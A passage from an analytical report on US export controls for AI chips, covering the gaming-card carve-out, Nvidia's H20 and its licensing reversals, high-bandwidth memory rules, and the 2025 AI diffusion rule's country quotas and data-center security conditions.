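The gaming carve-out depends on how a chip is designed and marketed, and no official examines what the buyer does with it. CSET reports that BIS and company lawyers consider whether the chip has features that only a data center needs, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and how the maker describes it in press releases and datasheets. Since April 2024, a seller who uses the notification exception has had to submit a datasheet or similar document showing the chip's design goal and how the company markets it, along with the chip's TPP and density.

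The way a chip is marketed can determine whether it needs a full license. Nvidia's L40S, a data-center card, uses the same die design as the RTX 4090, with more circuits enabled and twice the memory. Nvidia (2023) listed both cards among the products covered by the new rule, but the L40S needs a full license for China, while the RTX 4090 needs only a notification. If Nvidia had advertised the RTX 4090 for data centers, the same hardware would have needed a full license.

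BIS had set the rule to take effect on November 17, 2023, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that part of it applied immediately. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), that part covered Nvidia's data-center products with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The list did not include the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

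BIS was not sure it had drawn the distinction well. In the 2023 rule, it asked the public how to define more specifically which chips were not designed or marketed for data centers. It also asked for technical ways to stop large numbers of chips from working together, which would have directly limited how the chips could be used.

Nvidia had drawn a similar line for its own customers in late 2017, when it changed the license for its GeForce gaming cards' driver software to forbid use in data centers, except for blockchain processing. The company said it did not mean to stop researchers who used the cards on a small scale. The restriction helped protect sales of its far more expensive data-center chips, and Nvidia can also cite it if an official asks how it markets GeForce. But the license is a contract between Nvidia and its customers, and export officials do not enforce it. A card used in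 a data center in breach of the license is still a gaming card under 3A090.

### Cutting a gaming card to fit

At the end of 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for China. It has 14,592 of the small arithmetic units that Nvidia calls CUDA cores, against 16,384 in the RTX 4090. At the same clock rate this brings the TPP down to about 4,700:

5,285 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 4,707

The card's density is still about 7.7, far above 5.92, but density matters only for data-center chips. Nvidia took the card out of 3A090 entirely by removing 11 percent of the units, so sellers no longer had to notify anyone.

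This made little difference to Chinese gamers. Whether it mattered for AI depends on how useful gaming cards are for AI, and they are certainly useful for some of it. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two Nvidia gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep learning era. In November 2023 hardware news sites reported that workshops in China were moving the processors of RTX 4090s onto slimmer boards with coolers suited to servers. Zhao and colleagues report that a server costing about $10,000, with a single consumer GPU, can run the complete DeepSeek-V3 model at nearly 20 tokens per second, which is fast enough for one person. This works because the model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, so the rest can stay in the server's ordinary memory.

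None of this is close to training a frontier model. By TPP alone, about 6,100 RTX 4090s or 6,900 RTX 4090Ds would equal DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. But each card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, and its connection to other chips is less than a sixth as fast as the H800's. Even the H800's connection was slow enough to make DeepSeek redesign its training. So BIS's assumption that gaming cards are poor substitutes in large-scale training looks reasonable. With the carve-out, the rules do less to prevent smaller jobs, including running a finished model for a surveillance or military system, which BIS also said it was concerned about.

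### General-purpose processors

The thresholds also cover some chips that BIS probably never meant to control, including some central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a computer's operating system and most of its programs. In an analysis of more than 900 AI chip products, CSET found that three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 might need full licenses for export to China, while 13 of Intel's Xeon data-center processors appeared to fall under the notification exception. BIS left CPUs out of its list of chip types in 3A090 but named them in a broader entry for slower chips, which suggests that it did not expect CPUs to reach the 3A090 limits.

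The rules applied to CPUs because designers have been adding circuits for matrix multiplication to them, so that a server can run AI models without a separate chip. Alibaba Cloud already advertises Intel's Xeon CPUs as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and the South Korean company Naver has replaced Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for certain applications.

TPP is hard to calculate for these processors because their makers rarely publish a figure for operations per second. CSET estimated that figure by multiplying the operations per core per cycle by the number of cores and the clock rate. But a CPU has more than one clock rate, and BIS had not specified which to use. A processor might have 64 cores that each perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, and 1,500 square millimeters of logic. At a base rate of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP is about 1,990 and its density 1.3, so 3A090 does not cover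 it. At a boosted rate of 2.9 gigahertz, the figures are about 3,040 and 2.0, and a seller must notify BIS. CSET used the boosted rate where it could find one.

CSET points out that exempting CPUs would also have a drawback, since Chinese companies could run their models on CPUs and save their scarce AI chips for training. But keeping the control might push Chinese customers toward domestic processors, and China supplied 27 percent of Intel's revenue in 2023. CSET expected American designers to respond to the control by switching off the matrix circuits in the versions they sell to China.

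### Whether fixed limits are worth the trouble

The main argument for fixed limits is that sellers cannot reliably find out what Chinese buyers will do with a chip. BIS attributes this to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian firms and the armed forces share technology. The computer controls of the 1990s relied on sellers to tell civilian buyers in China from military ones, which they often couldn't do. A limit on TPP avoids this problem because TPP depends only on the chip.

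The 2022 version was less clear than Nvidia's phrase "clear test" implies. Commenters told BIS that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". BIS accepted this and replaced the old score with TPP, which it defined in terms of multiply-accumulates, but some ambiguity remained, as the CPU example shows. BIS rejected one commenter's complaint that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule as a whole.

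The best-known weakness of fixed limits is that companies can redesign chips to fit them. Intel did this as well as Nvidia, and CSET lists China versions of its Gaudi 2, Gaudi 3 and Data Center GPU Max. A redesign does not always mean that the rule has failed, because giving the buyer a worse chip is partly the aim. The rule did fail with the A800 and H800, because the feature Nvidia gave up mattered less than the speed it kept. The effect was lasting, since BIS could stop further sales in October 2023 but could not recall the chips already in China, and DeepSeek released V3 more than a year later.

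Correcting such mistakes requires revising the rules often, which creates new problems. CSET reported that the Biden administration expected to update the rules every year. Each update gives buyers a reason to stockpile and leaves manufacturers with products they can no longer sell. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the October revision could cancel $5 billion of Nvidia's orders from China, and that the company had been trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the rule took effect. Chinese cloud companies could no longer buy the A800 and H800, so Chinese chip designers gained customers who had fewer alternatives. BIS acknowledged that the controls might help Chinese suppliers in this way and said it would monitor them.

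In the 1990s officials kept raising the limits as ordinary computers improved, until the limits restricted very little. For AI chips, BIS instead kept the TPP limit of 4,800 in 2023 and added lower ones for dense data-center chips. This keeps the controls from weakening as they did in the 1990s, but ordinary products will reach a fixed limit as they improve, as the RTX 4090 and the Xeons did within about two years of the first rule. BIS wrote that it had exempted slower non-data-center chips so that the control would not spread to more of them over time, but the exemption stops at a TPP of 4,800. Unless BIS raises that figure, more gaming cards will cross it with each generation.

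The October 2023 bands still appear to be in force in December 2026. The January 2026 revision changed how officials review applications for some chips above the licensing thresholds but left the thresholds unchanged. A data-center chip still needs a full license if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A gaming chip still becomes subject to notification at a TPP of 4,800.

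## The H20: a chip weak at training and strong at running models

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to score just below the limits that BIS had set in October 2023. On November 9, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples and was "perfectly straddling the line" on speed and density. The H20 does arithmetic far more slowly than the H100 but reads its memory faster. American officials allowed its export, restricted it and allowed it again, and then Chinese officials told companies to stop ordering the chip.

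### How the H20 passed the 2023 test

The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 148 trillion at 16 bits. Both figures give the same TPP:

296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia made the H20 by cutting down the H100's silicon. With the H100's die area of 814 square millimeters, the performance density is

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

which matches the figure in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024).

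The H20 was about 1 percent below the 2023 rule's TPP limit of 2,400 and about 9 percent below the density limit of 3.2 that applied at that TPP. If Nvidia had enabled 2 percent more of the chip's arithmetic capacity, its TPP would have passed 2,400. The density limit would then have dropped to 1.6, which the H20 exceeded, so sellers would have had to notify BIS.

The density limit made the H20 wasteful, as BIS intended. Nvidia used a full-sized die to deliver 15 percent of the H100's TPP, so a buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100. But the rule did not limit memory or link speed. Nvidia gave the H20 96 gigabytes of memory and restored the link speed to 900 gigabytes per second, after cutting it to 400 for the H800. In *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, the engineer Chiao (2023) pointed out that the rule left room for chips with little computing power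 and high transfer rates, and gave the rumored H20 as an example.

### Why the memory mattered

Because a chip serving one user rereads every weight for each token, its speed limit is roughly its memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model. For a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes:

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

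| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Links | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Tokens per second for one user (memory limit) | 57 | 48 |
| Tokens per second for all users together (arithmetic limit) | 2,100 | 14,100 |

The H20 is about 20 percent faster for a single user, close to the advantage Patel and colleagues reported. Venkat Somala gives the same figure in *Ban the H20* and specifies that it applies when the chip serves few requests at a time. Somala, a former staff member of the House committee on competition with China, argued early on for restricting the chip.

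With more users, the H20's weak arithmetic starts to matter. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two per weight, which gives the limits in the last row of the table. The H20 reaches its limit at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 has overtaken it by about 45.

Long conversations shift the balance back toward the H20, because their working records also take up memory. After loading the 70-gigabyte model, an H20 has 26 gigabytes left for these records and an H100 has 10. The gap is proportionally smaller when an operator spreads the model over several chips. Somala reports that chips typically use about 10 percent of their peak arithmetic capacity when generating text, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training.

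Software also affects how the chips compare. DeepSeek found a way to shrink the working records by more than 90 percent. That lets all chips serve more users, but for short and medium-length texts it also makes arithmetic the bottleneck more often, which favors chips like the H100. To measure "inference performance", a regulator would therefore have to pick a model, a text length and a number of users.

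### Whether inference is a separate thing to control

The 2023 test made sense if the main danger was that China would train frontier models. The H20 is poor at training them. Matching the TPP of the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3 would take about 13,700 H20s.

But developers increasingly use inference to make better models. In reinforcement learning, a company could generate the model's many attempts at a task on H20s and keep its H800s for adjusting the weights. Developers also train models on synthetic data, or text that other models wrote. Somala describes a loop in which a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, produces good training examples. Developers use these to improve a base model, which then becomes a better reasoning model. He adds that AI agents doing research need inference, so a country with more inference capacity can explore more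 ideas at once.

Inference can also improve results without further training, because reasoning models tend to do better when they can run for longer. A trained model is useful to an army or an economy only if there are chips to run it on. A surveillance agency that wants to read a million messages an hour needs chips for inference, even if someone else trained the model. Senator Slotkin (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary that every chip sent to China narrows the gap between the American and Chinese armed forces.

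There is a reasonable case that inference chips are still safer to sell. Training frontier models on them wastes money and electricity. The H20 is especially slow at the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulations, which makes it poorly suited to simulating nuclear explosions. Tom's Hardware puts it at 34 to 67 times slower than the H100 at this arithmetic. China can also run models without the H20. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old may deliver 60 to 70 percent of the current generation's inference performance, and Chinese companies had stockpiled A100s, A800s and H800s. If these companies will run their models anyway, the United States might as well take the revenue and keep their programmers on American software.

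Somala draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that because inference chips stay useful for years, each one sold before a ban does more lasting damage to the policy.

The argument that the H20 is safer to sell is fairly good for one chip but much weaker for a million. In *The H20 Problem*, published in April 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. It called this more than six times the size of Colossus, the 200,000-chip data center of the American company xAI, but that comparison counts chips of very different speeds. The order was equivalent to about 200,000 H100s by TPP, roughly one Colossus, and to nearly 1.6 million by memory bandwidth. Even on the lower figure, the buyers would have had enough compute for very large training runs, if they could connect and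 power the chips.

### The December 2024 control on memory

BIS had already restricted the fast memory when sold separately. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another, which manufacturers mount beside the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) called HBM critical to both training and inference at scale, and added it to the control list as 3A090.c with its own measure:

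memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimeters

A stack with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter needs a license for China and the other embargoed countries. A stack of 100 square millimeters would reach that limit at 200 gigabytes per second. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. BIS chose density over bandwidth alone because a chip designer could otherwise get around the rule by using more stacks of smaller, slower memory.

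The HBM controls targeted Chinese chip design. Chinese AI chips depended on imported HBM, so BIS set a presumption of denial for buyers headquartered in China, but a presumption of approval for foreign companies operating there. An exception let American and allied firms send stacks with a density below 3.3 to packaging plants in China without a license. In many of these cases, the exporter had to count the stacks that came back inside finished chips and investigate any discrepancy above 1 percent.

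The rule excluded memory already packaged with a processor because BIS considered the controls on the finished chip sufficient. Those controls used TPP and performance density, which ignore memory, so Tencent could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM even though Huawei could no longer import HBM stacks. The exclusion was sensible as far as Huawei was concerned, since, as IFP notes, nobody can take the memory out of a finished chip and reuse it in another, but it did nothing to limit inference in China.

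IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. BIS could control any data-center chip packaged with restricted HBM, which would reuse existing definitions, or add memory bandwidth to the chip thresholds, which would be easier to adjust later. BIS published a memory-bandwidth ceiling for finished chips in its January 2026 rule on the H200. The delay also weakened the control on separate memory. According to IFP, news of the plan leaked almost six months early and Huawei stockpiled a year's supply.

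### The April 2025 license requirement

The government stopped H20 sales by citing an existing end-use control on supercomputers. The control required a license for many ordinary chips, including the H20, if the seller knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that performs at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second, within 41,600 cubic feet.

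IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s, at 74 trillion operations per second each, would reach the limit and fit into roughly 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles. To stay legal, the three buyers would have had to split their order among at least 494 separate clusters. The 74 trillion figure is for a shortened number format that Nvidia calls TF32. At the H20's standard 32-bit speed of 44 trillion, about 4,500 chips would reach the limit, and the buyers would have needed about 290 clusters. It is hard to believe that they planned to build either number of clusters.

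IFP's evidence of a past violation is weaker. Tencent's published code for its model Hunyuan-Large mentions H20s, but the instructions cover only fine-tuning, a short final stage of training. IFP estimates that the full training run would have taken four to nine months on 2,700 H20s and infers that Tencent probably used more chips. But Tencent had not disclosed how long training took.

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send H20s to China, any other embargoed country, or companies headquartered in one. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, says the requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and on April 14 they told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. AMD's MI308 needed a license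 too, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

Unlike the 2023 thresholds, this requirement left out TPP, whose limit the H20 had been designed to stay under, and used the two features that made the chip valuable. BIS also no longer had to show that a seller knew about a supercomputer, because every sale needed a license. The wording was vague, however. A chip with slow memory and links of 900 gigabytes per second would apparently be covered, but "combination thereof" gives no formula for a chip that falls a little short on both. The government also sent the notice directly to companies without first publishing a rule for others to read and comment on.

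### The reversal and the revenue share

Three months later the administration changed its mind. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump at the White House on July 10, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. Within days Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses "will be granted".

Officials gave several reasons. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted American firms to take market share from Huawei, as Lowe (2025) reported in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*. Fortune (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip and said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Fortune also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not want Huawei to set the standard in other countries.

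Trade was another reason. According to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025), Lutnick linked the sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets. China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in motors and weapons, and had cut off exports in response to American tariffs. Fortune judged that this pressure probably played a role. The H20 was as useful in a supercomputer in July as in April, so the official reason for the license requirement does not explain why the government relaxed it.

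Bessent had also claimed that Huawei and others already had an equivalent chip. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) replied that the administration had misled the public either in April, about why it imposed the control, or in July.

In August the government licensed H20 sales to some Chinese customers, and officials said they expected the government to receive 15 percent of the revenue. Late that month, on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress said the company had shipped nothing under the licenses and that no regulation set out the payment. She thought H20 sales could reach $2 billion to $5 billion in the following quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased. A revenue share pays the Treasury but does not make the chip less useful to a Chinese military laboratory, so it fits the trade argument for selling the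 chip better than the security argument for controlling sales.

### Beijing's response

The expected sales never came. OODAloop's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Lutnick's remark about addiction struck some senior Chinese leaders as "insulting" and intensified an existing effort to move away from foreign chips.

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes several other obstacles. After American lawmakers proposed mandatory control features in chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia said the chip had none. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products, as American law required. Nvidia had promised fair treatment when China approved its purchase of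 Mellanox, a networking company.

A Chinese agency also endorsed standards for how much computation a data-center chip performs per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. The H20 does about 74 operations on 8-bit numbers for each byte it reads, compared with about 590 for the H100. A minimum on that ratio could exclude the H20 because of its low computing power, which is also why it passed the American rule.

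Nvidia sold a total of about $60 million of H20s under the August licenses. At IFP's price of $12,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 of the 1.3 million chips Chinese companies had reportedly ordered in the spring. A 15 percent share of those sales would be $9 million.

### Nvidia's losses and the argument about rivals

Nvidia first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold H20s and purchase commitments, but the actual charge was $4.5 billion, according to Nvidia (2025). In the quarter to April 27, 2025, the company sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next quarter. The charge and the lost sales overlap, since the charge covers the cost of some chips that would have produced those sales. Nvidia later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

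Nvidia's larger complaint, made in its annual report, is that losing the Chinese data-center market helped rivals build up customers and developers, which they can use to challenge Nvidia worldwide. The complaint has some merit, because programmers write AI software for particular chips, and a company that has moved its code to Huawei's chips has less reason to move back. Huawei's sales in China also pay for its next design.

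Critics answered that Huawei could not make enough chips to replace Nvidia. Somala reports that Huawei planned to produce 400,000 AI chips in 2025, less than a third of the H20 order, including only 100,000 of its best model, the Ascend 910C. DeepSeek got about 60 percent of an H100's inference performance from that chip, or roughly half of an H20's. IFP adds that Huawei had used shell companies to get many of its dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and that Huawei's stockpiles might be enough for only about a million 910Cs. Under American regulations, "foreign availability" requires a comparable product in large enough quantities to make a control ineffective, and IFP concluded that the 910C failed that test.

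IFP also argued that because Nvidia could sell everything it made, every H20 took factory capacity from a chip for an American or allied buyer. Patel and colleagues had given this some support in 2023, when they no longer expected the supply of advanced packaging to catch up with demand, because the H20 would use so much of it. The argument was weaker for H20s that Nvidia had already built, as the $4.5 billion charge showed.

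These replies deal mostly with the short run, while Nvidia is worried about what Huawei can sell in five or ten years. The effect of American controls on those future sales is hard to separate from that of Chinese policy. Rhodium Group points out that the plan to keep China dependent on American technology conflicts with China's own goal of ending that dependence. Beijing discouraged H20 purchases after Washington had allowed them, so at least some of Huawei's protection came from its own government. Nvidia has meanwhile grown quickly without the Chinese market. In August 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, and it assumed no sales of data-center processors to China in its forecast for the next quarter.

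## The 2025 diffusion rule: chip quotas by country

On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended US licensing of AI chips to the whole world and set quotas for most of it. Earlier rules had covered China and a few dozen other countries, and none had limited how many chips a country could buy. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It removed most of the text in November 2026 without ever enforcing the quotas.

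### Three groups of countries

The rule required a license for every destination for chips that reached the upper limits of the 2023 test. Exceptions relaxed this requirement for some buyers, dividing the world into three groups, compared with four tiers in the 1990s.

| Group | Members | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Favored | The United States and 18 partners. In Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Elsewhere: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand | No license, once the buyer had certified how it would use the chips |
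| Middle | Every other country without an American arms embargo, such as Poland, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia | No license for small purchases, a national quota for larger ones, and higher limits for approved data-center operators |
| Embargoed | Macau and the countries in Group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Presumption of denial, as before |

Under BIS's criteria, a country in the favored group needed government measures against the diversion of advanced technology and an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies. BIS did not publish findings on individual countries.

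A company could buy chips without a license only if its headquarters and the site receiving the chips were both in the favored group of countries. A German company could equip a data center in Frankfurt without a license, but not one in Warsaw. Buyers also had to promise not to transfer the chips to anyone outside the group, and not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

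The rule also required a license to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt. Closed models less capable than the best open one were also exempt, because an adversary would gain nothing by stealing them.

### Why BIS wanted a worldwide rule

BIS's first reason was to prevent diversion. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries that required no license. If every large sale needed permission, officials could see where the chips were going and who would own them. BIS thought there was some risk of theft or diversion even in allied countries with good export controls.

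BIS also wanted to keep the largest clusters in places it trusted. It had based the 2022 and 2023 rules on the judgment that even a few advanced chips could help a hostile army. The new rule dealt with quantities of chips large enough to train frontier models, which BIS expected to make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance. Developers were planning clusters many times larger than any that existed. BIS hoped to delay the spread of such clusters to gain time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards.

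BIS also wanted to avoid restricting ordinary uses of AI. It wrote that AI could improve health care, climate modeling and education, and that foreign companies might find uses that American companies would not. People everywhere could still use the most advanced models over the internet. Approved operators could rent out chips for inference, even to customers in the middle group. BIS argued that American AI companies needed to build some data centers abroad to keep their lead.

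### What the quotas amounted to

A buyer in the middle group could import up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 H100s

The limit applied to the whole corporate group, so a company could not multiply it by setting up subsidiaries. The seller had to ship to the buyer without a distributor and give BIS the buyer's statement that it was within the limit. The seller also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. Researchers later proposed tying this exception to security features in the chips.

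Larger purchases needed a license and counted against a national quota of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Officials would presume approval until a country had used up its quota, then apply a "policy of denial". A government that gave the US government satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips could receive up to double its quota, or about 100,000 H100s. No country was listed for this increase when BIS published the rule.

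If an H100 sustains 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed in training, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, a cluster of 1,700 would need nearly five years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which the rule controlled a model's weights, while a cluster of 50,000 would need about two months. So a middle-group country that put its whole quota into one data center could have trained a model that BIS considered dangerous. The quota could constrain such a country mainly because frontier models were using more and more compute, and because few countries would give all their chips to one developer.

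Under the small-buyer exception, a buyer could have imported more computing power in two years than the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3 had, without using any of its country's quota.

### How approved operators could exceed the quotas

Companies that ran data centers could apply to become "validated end users". A national authorization covered one company in one country and was open to companies from anywhere outside the embargoed group. Its limits rose over time:

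| Period | Limit per company in each country (million TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Approved operators' chips did not count against the national quota, and one country could have several such operators. Three of them could together have held 960,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, more than 19 times the quota. The quota therefore limited imports by unapproved buyers but not a country's total computing power.

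A universal authorization let a company from the favored group build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed countries. The company could put at most 25 percent of its AI computing power in the middle group and at most 7 percent in any one of those countries. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. With a million H100-equivalents, it could have installed up to 250,000 in the middle group, including up to 70,000 in Poland.

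Operators owed extensive security in return:

- Their data centers had to meet the requirements of FedRAMP High, an American government standard for cloud services that hold sensitive data, and pass an outside audit every year.
- Server areas could have no windows. The site needed either a guard patrol around the clock or intrusion sensors with a response time of 15 minutes.
- Operators had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country.
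- Twice a year, they had to report how many chips they had bought, installed, moved and lost.
- They had to stop depending on AI chips and advanced networking equipment from Chinese companies.
- Without permission, they could not train a controlled model outside the favored group, or rent out chips to an outside company for that purpose.

Applicants for a national authorization also had to list their customers and explain how they would verify that the chips had stayed in the country. The rule suggested measuring how long signals take to travel between a chip and nearby secure servers. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, a short travel time shows that the chip is close to the server.

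The rule's safeguards gave officials much more information than those of the 1990s about where the hardware was and who was using it, but still relied on operators to know what their customers were doing.

### Whether the rule ignored use and size

In an April 2025 submission, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) disputed BIS's claim to have left most AI technology alone. It argued that the rule covered mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size", including consumer products and older chips used in education and agriculture.

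Size mattered under the diffusion rule, since a buyer of 1,000 H100s needed no license and a buyer of 10,000 did. Use mattered in the conditions for approved operators. The license requirement formally covered consumer products that were fast enough, such as the RTX 4090, but BIS extended an existing exception so that sellers could ship gaming cards without notice anywhere outside the embargoed group.

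SIA's objection is much stronger against the national quota. If ten companies had each bought 5,000 H100s for separate data centers, they would have used up their country's quota, even though none of them had a cluster near the frontier. A weather service that then wanted 2,000 more would have faced the policy of denial, and it could not have gotten an exemption by showing that its work was harmless. The quota capped a country's total purchases because officials could count those, but the danger BIS described came from large clusters.

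SIA also thought the small-buyer limit was already out of date, because some of its members had raised their products' TPP nearly fourfold in two years. The limit would cover only about 425 chips that were four times as fast as the H100. Those chips would do the same work as 1,700 H100s, so the buyer would not be worse off at first. But ordinary demand for computing power was growing too. The rule raised the limits for approved national operators eightfold by 2027 but kept the small-buyer limit and the national quota fixed.

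Quotas could also distort competition. Companies would have had reason to apply early and for more than they needed, and SIA warned that one large cloud company could take a country's entire quota. BIS tried to prevent hoarding by requiring a firm purchase order and generally limiting licenses to one year. Those rules would discourage speculative applications, but not large applications backed by real orders. The largest cloud companies had less reason to use the quota if they could get universal authorizations. SIA also objected to these authorizations, because it thought they would concentrate the market in a few companies that could meet the conditions.

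A chip may cross several borders during manufacturing, and SIA feared that officials would count its TPP against each country's quota. Under another rule from the same week, BIS presumed that advanced wafers and dies were controlled chips unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. BIS had exempted shipments from the quotas if they qualified for its Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which covered private companies that develop, make or store chips. That solved much of the problem, but SIA pointed out that the exception did not cover repair and refurbishment.

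### The objections of the middle group

The favored list divided US allies. It included 10 of the European Union's 27 members and left out the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Austria. SIA complained that more than twenty NATO allies were in the middle group. The correct number is 19 of the alliance's 32 members, which still supports the complaint.

The European Commission objected on the day Washington announced the rule. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that it should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. Companies can normally move goods freely within the EU's single market, but under the diffusion rule a French company would have needed American authorization to move its chips from Lyon to Lisbon.

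Countries in the middle group also had the same quota regardless of size, as SIA noted in comparing India with Luxembourg. Fifty thousand H100s would be one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 14 in Luxembourg.

BIS had a partial answer to this. Uniform quotas were simple because BIS did not have to judge how much computing power each country deserved. India could also have attracted several approved operators with hundreds of thousands of chips each, and its companies could still have used American models over the internet. But these remedies depended on Washington's approval. One part of the rule made a national authorization conditional on an arrangement between the two governments, while another said only that the United States might seek assurances. A country with poor relations with Washington could not count on that approval.

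The rule also drew a legal objection, that a government had no forum in which to contest its classification. BIS accepted public comments, but the comment period ended on the day companies had to start complying. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first and from the ordinary procedure for challenging agency decisions in American courts. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid export quotas but make an exception for national security, and the United States maintains that each country may judge for itself when the exception applies. The organization's appeals body had also been unable to hear cases since 2019, so the losing side could block a ruling by appealing it.

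BIS never explained why Portugal deserved different treatment from Spain. The usual defense is that governments have always decided who may buy their sensitive technology, and that nobody has a right to American chips. This is a good defense of the power to classify countries, but it does not explain the classifications BIS chose. A government could negotiate for a larger quota, but the rule described no procedure for joining the favored group. SIA suggested using the country groups already in export law, which would have placed more of the allies with the trusted partners.

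### The risk of sending buyers to China

SIA's main commercial argument was that quotas would make the United States look like an unreliable supplier and push customers toward alternatives, even inferior ones. It pointed out that Alibaba was promoting its cloud services abroad and that Huawei had opened a data center in Egypt and released an Arabic language model.

Huawei could not have replaced many American chips in 2025. By DeepSeek's estimate of the Ascend 910C's inference performance, replacing one country's quota of 50,000 H100s would have taken about 83,000 910Cs, most of Huawei's planned production that year. The requirement that approved operators stop depending on Chinese chips would also have hurt Huawei.

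The risk was more serious in the long run because BIS had set no quotas for the years after 2027 and planned to review them annually. A government planning a data center that would run for a decade could not know how many chips it could buy later, so it had some reason to keep a Chinese supplier available. The Trump administration took this risk seriously but handled it differently. It dropped the quotas and issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

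### Eighteen months without enforcement

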